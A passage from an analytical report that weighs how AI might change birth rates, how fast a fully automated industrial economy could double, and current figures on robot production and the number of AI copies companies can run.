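Adserà expects AI to affect births through four channels. The first is the job market, and another is medicine. Clinics already use AI to choose embryos and time fertility treatment. Better treatment could matter for people who become secure only in their late thirties, the age at which the Swedish men and women differed most. It would help people who already want children, and mainly wealthier ones unless it is publicly funded.

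AI also influences who meets whom. Online platforms have been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013. Their algorithms tend to match people of similar education, which could concentrate income in some couples and leave less educated people without partners. But dating sites also help some people, such as highly educated women in Germany, who were more likely to marry partners they met online.

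The fourth channel is the advice and pictures of family life that algorithms select for each user. Adserà says much more research is needed on whether these change the number of children people want. Her essay is mainly about differences between groups over the next 20 years, and she does not predict whether total births will rise or fall.

### A model in which parents choose

The growth models earlier in this report fixed human population growth in advance. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, lets households choose how many children to have. Young adults divide their time between paid work and children and save for old age, while firms use workers, ordinary capital and AI capital. With his assumptions about what people value, the household's choice works out as

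n = (1 + d/w) / (κ × (2 + γβ))

Here n is the number of children, w is the wage and d is the household's income from owning firms. κ is the share of a parent's time that each child takes, γ is the chance of living to retirement, and β is the weight people give to their future.

Becker's point follows from the equation. If wages and dividends both double, d/w stays the same and so does the number of children, because the extra income exactly offsets the extra cost of time. The number of children rises only if dividends rise faster than wages or each child takes less time.

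Reducing the time that children take would raise the number of children much more than increasing dividends would. Wabenga Yango sets κ at about 0.19, and his other values imply that dividends are about 13% of a full-time wage, so doubling dividends relative to wages would raise the number of children by 11%. If machines cut the time each child takes by 28%, as the AI researchers guessed for care work, the number would rise by 39%.

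In his own, more modest experiment, a small, temporary improvement in AI raises output by 0.11% and wages by 0.027%, and births rise only marginally. A similar-sized rise in the chance of surviving to retirement lowers births by about 0.2%, because people save more for old age. If AI also led to medicine that extended lives, this fall in births could outweigh the rise.

The results depend on how easily AI can replace workers. Wabenga Yango puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital at 2, a value at which more AI raises wages. He reports that above about 3, both wages and births would fall. He considers such values implausible because past estimates for capital and labour are much lower, but those estimates describe machines that could not do most human jobs. The equation also suggests that wages alone do not determine whether births rise or fall. When wages are lower,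 parents give up less income to care for children, so a household with steady dividends would have more children.

The model helps separate these effects, but its numbers are a poor guide to an economy of abundance. It sets n at 2 to resemble the American fertility rate, yet in its equations each household of young adults then produces two such households, so the population doubles every generation. Raising children in the model takes time but no money, so a collapse in wages cannot make them unaffordable. Parents can spend their time only on work or children. If machines made paid work pointless, people in the model would spend all their time on children and have about five each.

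### What people would do with their time

The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, imagines a world in which robots of human intelligence do almost all the work and everyone lives like a billionaire. People might have so many entertaining things to do that births would fall even further. Or technology might make raising children cheap and much more fun, and large families might give meaning to lives without work. Sumner says he has no idea which would happen.

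An AI companion that is always available and seems patient and interested could replace a partner for some people, which might lower birth rates. In the Swedish results, money had the largest effect on births among people who were unmarried and childless when they won, probably in part because it helped them find partners sooner. If companions kept many people from looking for a partner, cheap childcare would not make up for it. This is conjecture, and companions might also help shy people gain confidence.

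Surveys also give some support to the optimistic possibility. People in many rich countries say they want around two children, more than they have on average. Removing the obstacles to having them might bring births back to about the replacement rate. Reaching six births per woman would require people to want far more children than they now say they do.

### Whether large families win in the end

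Shulman's minority with large families could outnumber everyone else even if average preferences never changed, and simple arithmetic shows how.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 women, one belongs to a group whose women average three surviving daughters, or about six children. Of those daughters, 85% stay in the group. Women outside the group, including daughters who leave it, average 0.75 surviving daughters, as in a country with a fertility rate of about 1.5.

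| Generations | In the group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 563 | 570 |
| 4 | 42 | 327 | 369 |
| 6 | 275 | 246 | 521 |
| 8 | 1,788 | 547 | 2,335 |

The total population falls to just over a third of its starting size before it recovers. The group becomes a majority after six generations, or about 170 years, and the population then grows quickly.

This depends on family size and the share of children who stay both remaining high for that long. If 85% stay, the group needs about 1.2 surviving daughters per woman, or roughly 2.4 children, to keep its size. If its families become smaller than that, it shrinks along with everyone else. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues argued more generally in a 2022 research note in *Demography* that long-run growth is not guaranteed even if children of large families tend to have large families themselves. A group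 must also have enough children, and enough of them must follow its example.

There are historical reasons to doubt that both conditions will last. Births have fallen in nearly every society that grew rich, including many with strong religious traditions, and even among the Hutterites. Governments have had little success reversing these declines. China ended its one-child policy in 2015, and Sumner notes that births rose in 2016 and 2017 and then plunged.

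Israel is an exception, a rich country where women have about three children on average. Ultra-Orthodox women there have about six, and even secular Jewish women have more than women in most of Europe. The Amish have also kept large families in the United States for more than a century. Selection therefore seems more likely to favour a few groups that are well insulated from the surrounding culture than large families in general.

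Machines could make it easier for families in such groups to raise ten children by making food, housing and care cheap. But if accepting the machines also brought AI tutors and outside entertainment into the home, more of those children might leave the group, and those who stayed would need larger families to make up for the loss.

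## Calculations of how fast automated industry could copy itself

Human population growth depends on parents wanting children, but a company will build another factory whenever it expects a profit. The growth of the robot population therefore depends mainly on engineering, especially on how long a complete set of factories, power stations and robots would take to produce another. No such set exists, so researchers have estimated this time from designs on paper and from records of what existing industries buy, own and produce.

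### Closure in practice

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory of about 100 tonnes that would copy itself on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, processing plants would extract metals and other materials from it, and machine tools would turn these into parts for a second factory, all on solar power. The designers aimed for one copy a year. The hardest parts to make on the Moon, such as computer chips and precision bearings, weigh little but need long chains of specialised equipment, so the designers were prepared to import them from Earth.

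Even small imports become a problem as factories multiply. If 4% of each 100-tonne factory has to come from Earth, the first copy needs four tonnes of imported parts. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories, which need about 2,000 tonnes. Once rockets can't deliver enough parts, the number of factories stops doubling.

In 2013, the NASA engineer Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with partial closure instead. They would land about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. The first machines would make only crude parts, and the electronics would come from Earth. Each generation would make a larger share of the next, until the system needed no imports.

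On Earth, closure is easier in one respect, because existing industries already make every kind of machine they use. Workers are the one essential input that factories can't produce. If robots and AI systems could do all the work, the world economy would have full closure, though a single company or small country would still depend on others.

### Why a robot's payback time is not a doubling time

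Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an hour. If it works around the clock, it does about $263,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

As with Shulman's chip, a short payback time does not mean the economy could double that fast. The robot's work is worth $30 an hour only if it has a factory, tools, steel and electricity. Twice as many robots need roughly twice as much of each, and a power station takes far longer than six weeks to produce the equivalent of another power station. The $30 wage also reflects a shortage of workers, which the robots would end.

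Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published the calculations behind his article as a series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). They show that the cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy can grow. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in an economy growing as fast as it can, and making robots and computing free would shorten its doubling time only from 1.2 years to 1.1.

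Robots could still multiply faster than the rest of the economy for a while, as companies put them into existing factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that their number could double within months even if only robots' earnings funded new ones. Outside investment could speed up this growth until the market was saturated.

### Von Neumann's growth rate

Besides designing a self-copying automaton, von Neumann calculated how fast an economy can grow when its industries have to supply one another. Two industries are enough to show how this works.

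Suppose a machine in a machine shop builds two new machines a year, each from 20 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Any machine can do either job, and neither job needs people. Each new machine then takes half a year of machine time in the shop and two years in the steelworks, two and a half years in total. With 20 machines in the shop and 80 in the steelworks, a stock of 100 can build 40 more each year. The stock grows at 40% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, growth falls to 30% and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years.

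The economy can grow only as fast as the whole chain allows. That is much slower than the shop's own rate, at which each machine builds its replacement in six months. Growth also depends on how the machines are split between the industries. With 50 machines in each, the steelworks would make 500 tonnes of steel, enough for only 25 new machines, and the shop would stand idle three quarters of the time.

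The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all the industries can keep growing together if they reinvest everything. For any number of industries, it is the value of g for which

x = U·x + W·x + g × C·x

where x is a list of every industry's yearly output, with all of them above zero. U·x is the part of output that industries use up, such as steel and electricity. W·x replaces equipment and buildings as they wear out. C·x is the whole stock of equipment and buildings, which grows at the rate g.

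### Binder's estimate

Binder filled in this equation with 2017 US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, what equipment and buildings it owns, and how fast they wear out. His technical account uses the 398 industries for which he could match each product to the industry that makes it. He then added robots and computing to replace each industry's workers, assuming that these machines could do all the work but that production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017.

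The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment waits one month and new buildings six before use | 18 | 14 | 9 |
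| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects robot-run plants to fall between the last two columns. His headline doubling times, about one year without construction delays and well under two years with them, come from the first four rows.

This is much faster than the 28% a year that the simple growth formula gave with everything reinvested. That formula counted all capital, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals, which an economy doesn't need in order to build more factories. Binder's fastest-growing economy consists largely of construction, machinery and metals, and runs its equipment for more hours.

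It would also leave nothing for people to consume. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of what it produced, output and consumption would both double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, because it is about twice the ten or eleven months in the middle column. With delays and costlier mining included, the technical account gives 26 months for an economy that reinvests a little over half of its output. Raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least another three doublings.

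The main strength of this estimate is that it describes production methods that companies have actually used. It also doesn't depend on anything specific to the United States. Using less detailed data and assuming free labour, Binder found doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

The cost of replacing workers is less certain. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu, and the plausible values in his source span four orders of magnitude. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth much, but his technical tables show that it would raise the doubling time from 11 months to 18. In a discussion with readers, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth substantially,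 though he expected them to fall quickly.

### Construction delays

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and an economy that could double in a year loses a lot by waiting. The third part of Binder's series gives a simple formula for the loss. If k is the growth rate without delays and τ is the number of years between making a piece of equipment and using it, the actual growth rate g satisfies

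g = k × e^(−g × τ)

where e is about 2.718. If k is 100% a year, a delay of six months cuts growth to 70%, and a delay of two years cuts it to 43%. Making the machines twice as productive, so that k is 200%, raises growth with a two-year delay only from 43% to 60%. Once delays are long, better machines don't help much.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Materials wait on average about half the construction time before the factory opens, because some arrive at the start and others just before the opening. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish a typical factory in three to six months.

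Companies could also redesign production for an economy without human workers. They could do without offices and payroll departments, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with costly machinery. If robots made labour cheap again, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better design to copy than a modern one with five. With all these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, but he calls the changes a "grab bag" with many uncertainties.

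### Starting from today's economy

Today's mix of industries is wrong for rapid growth, as the half-and-half split was in the two-industry example. Construction would have to rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

In the second part of the series, Binder simulates a planner who holds consumption at its present level and directs everything else towards growth. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take the longest because they are already large industries and need a lot of equipment to expand. If people consume half of output and new equipment can't be used for six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. If plants run day and night, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

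A small part of the economy could also start the process. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of US output, about what the country now invests in physical capital, into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years, or in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%.

A real boom would probably be less orderly. The planner knows from the first day how many mines and power stations everyone will need, while companies would have to guess and would sometimes build the wrong things. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. More people might even take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

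### Forethought's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and advising each worker. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology replaces these factories with tiny machines that can copy themselves much faster.

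They expect the first stage to increase physical output roughly tenfold, but only once. More productive workers would account for a factor of two, better-run companies for a factor of three, and people moving from office jobs to manual work for another factor of two.

Multiplying these factors together probably gives too high a figure. Some companies are more productive partly because they have better workers, so the first two factors overlap. Doubling the number of manual workers also would not double output unless machines and materials doubled too. Binder is far more cautious about the gain from better management. According to the statistics he uses, the best tenth of factories produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of that gap.

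For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One divides American manufacturers' physical capital by the value they add each year. In 2022 they added $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would take about two years to produce an amount equal to their own capital. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to a year or less because AI could manage the factories better. But the ratio covers only manufacturing, and a self-copying industry would also need mines and power stations, which Binder's method includes.

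Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from the payback time of a $100,000 robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at twice the usual pace might do six times as much work, so it would pay for itself in about five months. They lengthen this to a doubling time of one to two years because the economy would have to build new factories as well as robots, then halve it, assuming that AI does the design and management at almost no cost. They trust this method less than the first. Their conclusions range from about a year in the main text to a few years in the appendix.

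The estimates of later doubling times use experience curves, which describe how the cost of a product falls as companies make more of it. In most industries, production has to double between one and five times before cost halves. If robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar extend this to the largest number of robots Earth could power. Much as Shulman did, they assume that these robots get 5% of the planet's sunlight, enough for 10^14 of them. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold. The doubling time then falls from a year to a few hours on their middle assumption about costs, and to less than a second on their most optimistic one. The latter result shows how unreliable it is to extend these curves so far.

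The billionfold increase also applies only to humanoid robots. The factories, mines and power stations needed to build them already exist on a large scale, so they have less room to grow. People already use about 18 trillion watts, and 5% of sunlight is only about 550 times as much, which is about nine doublings. If costs halve after every three doublings, industry as a whole would become about eight times as fast over those nine doublings, and a doubling time of one year would fall to about six weeks. If costs halve after every five doublings, it would fall only to about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

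### Comparisons with fast-breeding organisms

Some living things can replicate in far less than a year. In good conditions, populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. They think flies and rats are better comparisons than bacteria because animals with brains can do more complicated things.

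Animal populations rarely keep growing at these rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that predators, disease and food shortages hold them back but would not affect an advanced industry in the same way. Engineers can also plan ahead, unlike evolution.

But fruit flies and rats have a large advantage that robots would lack. Their food already contains the sugars, fats and proteins they need, so in terms of closure they resemble a factory that buys most of its parts, whereas a self-sufficient industry has to start from rock, air and sunlight.

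Plants and algae are a better comparison because they build themselves from simple materials. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* mentioned duckweed, a tiny floating plant, as evidence that a solar-powered system could collect the energy used to build it in a day or two. In the fourth part of his series, Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but argues that they could not power an economy because they cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

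Some organisms double within days, so physics allows replication that fast, but machines that have to mine ore, melt steel and make chips may not be able to match it. Organisms also mostly just copy themselves, while an economy needs maker-replicators, which make other products too.

Small machines might copy themselves faster for ordinary mechanical reasons. An engineer who read Binder's third part had calculated that a machine shop with human workers could copy itself in about a year. Most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size. This speedup, along with round-the-clock work and cheaper machines, cut his estimate to about five weeks. He admitted that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not follow this rule. The finished products would also be tiny, and the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

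### Tasks, permits and chips

Some tasks may resist automation and limit growth, which is the weak-link objection that Jones raises about the economy as a whole. Binder replies that many of those tasks, such as childcare and singing, are irrelevant to industry. Even if industry still needed people for one task in 20, workers could move to that task from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before industry needed more workers. Engineers might automate the last tasks in that time.

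As in the growth models, this works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks, and few could quickly learn to repair the machines that print computer chips.

Several readers of the first part worried about chips. One thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is very complex and has long waits for equipment. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for the waits by expanding chip production earlier, though he said he had not studied the question in detail. His tables contain only one average for each industry, so they can't show delays caused by a single machine from one supplier.

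Permits could cause longer delays than construction. Binder assumes that they take no time in his estimate of four to eight months. He argues elsewhere that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AI will be able to do all human work by 2030 or 2050. That argument works for a delay that happens once, but requiring a permit for every new mine, power line and factory would delay each doubling. Companies could apply years in advance without tying up much equipment, but if officials approved only a fixed number of projects each year, output could not keep doubling.

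### Energy and minerals

Mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its cost have a limited effect. Copper is one of the metals most likely to become scarce. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment, because companies would have to use poorer ore. In his model, a tenfold increase in the equipment needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers growth only from 79% a year to 77%. Aluminium, which is very abundant, could replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder's estimate for copper stops being reliable once the metal makes up less than about 0.1% of the rock, because it is then locked inside other minerals and takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

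Oil would run short first. Building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels and batteries, or with nuclear power, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17 or 18 months. The solar figure includes only four hours of storage, which a reader called far too little, and Binder agreed.

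Today's solar farms also limit growth. They take about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to build the same solar capacity again, counting everything that goes into them, so an economy running on them can't grow faster than about 64% a year. In the fourth part, Binder designs a much lighter system, with panels of thin plastic film that last only a year. A complete system, with storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, could produce as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The system and the factories that make it could double in about two weeks, or up to a month if transport is slow.

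Nobody has built such a system. It relies on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make on a large scale. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories. The system would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine by the time it reached about 100 trillion watts, less than six times present energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium. The calculation weakens the argument that a shortage of energy rules out doubling times of a few months, but robots and chips have longer supply chains and might still take longer to double.

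### Whether anyone would want it, and who could refuse

Another reader of the first part asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In the fastest-growing economy, though, most of the output is machinery and buildings for making more machinery, which other factory owners buy. Others in the discussion suggested that governments might keep expanding industry to win an arms race. Growth would then depend on what a few owners and governments wanted, and they might well decide they had enough.

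Governments could also ban an automated economy, but Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because such an economy could be built almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable. If one country refused, another would build one and soon have far more industry. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much. A ban would therefore need nearly every country's agreement, and countries would always be tempted to break it.

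Closure is a bigger obstacle than this reply implies. A small country that welcomed robots would still need chips, machine tools and materials from abroad, and only a few countries can make the most advanced chips. If those countries refused to export them, the small country would have to build the missing industries first, which could take many years. A ban by a few governments could therefore delay an industrial explosion even if others wanted one. Binder's argument is much stronger for a country as large as the United States or China, which could make most of what it needed.

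Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, on a forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair reading, because Binder assumes full automation from the start and accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if machines never achieve it.

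### Sunlight and waste heat

On Earth, the limited supply of energy would eventually stop physical industry from growing. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, some 330 times what people use today. That is a little over eight doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would reach that level in less than nine years. Covering a tenth of the land would allow only about five doublings. Better efficiency or panels at sea would add a few more.

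Other sources of energy run into the problem of waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a furnace or a computer. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, in about 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and by then the surface would be hot enough to boil water. If energy use doubled every year instead, it would reach that level in about 13 years.

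The heat would cause serious trouble much earlier. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If fusion or nuclear plants added 1% to this, they would warm the planet more than half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. That 1% is about 60 times present energy use, which is only six doublings away. Solar power adds much less heat because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels absorb more of it than pale desert does.

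Computing faces the same limit, since chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore treats thermodynamics, rather than the supply of chips, as the final constraint on computing's growth. More efficient chips would allow more AI copies for the same heat, and factories in space could release their heat without warming the Earth. An industry that stays on Earth and uses energy about as efficiently as today's could double roughly five to ten times before reaching these limits.

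## Production figures for robots and running AI copies

Nobody can check Binder's doubling times against a real case yet, but companies report how many robots they build and how much computing power they use. These figures show how fast the populations of robots and running AI copies are growing while people still do most of the work of building them.

### Robots built in 2025

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the world's yearly output of five kinds of robot. Their doubling times are for the growth in that output from 2022 to 2025.

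| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from a very low base. If it kept doubling every six months, factories would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity and the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Customers use them for inspection and security, and a basic model now costs only about $1,600.

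Production of robotic arms, which already do a great deal of work in car and electronics factories, is growing slowest, though it may be speeding up again. China made 635,000 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 29% more than a year earlier, according to official figures reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*. At that rate output would double in under three years. The official count evidently includes more kinds of machine than Epoch's, since its seven-month total for China exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world in a year.

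Counts of humanoid robots also depend on the definition. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is about as many as Epoch estimates the whole world built in 2025, but only 921 of UBTECH's were full-size. The full-size figure is more useful for counting robots that might one day replace factory workers.

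### Surges in wartime

Denain and Rivière also asked how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For comparison, they looked at industries that had faced a sudden rise in demand. In the table, a factor of 1.25 means output grew 25% a year, and the last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Industry | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
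|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

One estimate of the likely acceleration for robots is 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots would then double every five to eight months, and production of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

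This range leaves out the largest and smallest values in the table. The smallest is for drones, the only robots in the table, and with that value the output of robotic arms would still take more than two and a half years to double. But a robot that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, so companies would have stronger reasons to expand. Unlike wartime governments, though, they couldn't order car factories to switch to their product, as governments did for tanks.

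### Factories and gearboxes

Companies must build or refit factories before they can expand robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money could open a robot factory in China in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, so the 168 days that Binder cites for it cover only part of the wait. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but companies can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

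Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière think 40,000 to 120,000 people could run them, based on staffing at battery and car plants. That looks low compared with RoboFab, the factory they use as a guide to floor space, where the American company Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio of workers to floor space, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 workers. Bigger plants would probably need fewer workers per robot, but RoboFab is also an optimistic guide to output, since it now makes 150 to 500 robots a year and its target is 10,000.

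Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit, because manufacturers make two million a year and each robot uses four.

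That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, and output would reach it in roughly two and a half years at the present growth rate. The real limit is lower because other industries also buy reducers. More dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more.

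But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They don't require clean rooms, and Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

### Possible output in 2030

The forecast is for a scenario in which a breakthrough in what robots can do causes demand to surge at the end of 2027. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

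| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The world has about 3.5 billion workers. Building 10 million humanoids a year would be an enormous increase, but at that constant rate factories would need 350 years to build one for each worker. If output doubled every year from that level, they would need less than nine years. The growth rate after 2030 therefore matters more than the number of robots built in 2030.

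The forecast can't give that growth rate because it leaves out robots building robots. Denain and Rivière assume throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They expect capable robots to speed up construction and parts manufacturing, but only after the first few waves of production. Even Binder's simulation of the US economy, which includes robots building robots, has only about 20 million robots after four years.

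### Robots that work in robot factories

Robotic arms already help to make other robots, and two makers of humanoids now use their own products in their factories. In 2021, Gershenson and Čejková described factories where robots build robots as fiction, which is no longer quite accurate.

UBTECH opened a plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 and advertises it as "robots building robots". Gasgoo reported that UBTECH's Cruzr robots unstack and load materials and carry them around the plant alongside human staff. Specialised machines, robotic arms and people do most of the delicate assembly, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

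Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* gives a more impressive account, in which robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up small components and install them. These robots may be the robotic arms. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do. In January 2026 the company said its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

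The plant also depends on parts from elsewhere, so it has low closure. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the components that come from China's wider manufacturing network. Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* reported that UBTECH's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, has called mass production inseparable from the Chinese supply chain.

UBTECH says the line can finish a robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. Each robot spends much longer than ten minutes in the plant, including more than four hours of tests. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one working shift a day. Running the line day and night would produce about 50,000 a year. But UBTECH's figures are design targets for a newly opened factory, and analysts quoted by Khaama Press doubt that customers will buy even 10,000 a year soon.

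The second case is 1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO. Its robots move materials inside its factory, and the company makes its own motors, tendons, hands, batteries and computing modules, according to Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*. Closure is higher here than at Liuzhou, though the computing modules still need chips from other companies. 1X plans to build 10,000 robots a year at first and over 100,000 by the end of 2027.

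In both factories, the robots do some of the carrying, while people or other machines do most of the assembly. Assembly labour would be quick to replace if the robots were good enough. Suppose RoboFab reached its target of 10,000 robots a year with 500 staff, and each robot could do half of one person's work. The factory would need 1,000 robots to replace its staff, which is about five weeks of output. Replacing the mines, steelworks and gearbox factories that supply it would take far longer.

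### Estimating the number of AI copies

The number of AI copies that a company can run at once is

number of copies = computing power available / computing power one copy needs

The output of AI chips can be measured in tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing the total by 35 gives the number of copies that could run at once.

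| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

These copies share chips and a stored model. A rack of 72 chips holds the model once, in about 500 gigabytes of memory, and uses it to answer thousands of requests together. Each request also needs its own working memory, about 280 megabytes if the model has read 8,000 tokens. This working memory grows with the length of the text, and the chips have to reread all of that memory for every token they write. A copy working through a large body of computer code can therefore use 40 times as much computing capacity as one answering a short question.

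### From copies to workers

Counting AI copies as workers requires an assumption about how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) compares different assumptions. It estimates that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

| How to define one worker's day | Tokens per day | "Digital workers" at OpenAI |
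|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people eight hours | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain (10^15 operations a second) | not used | about 100,000 |

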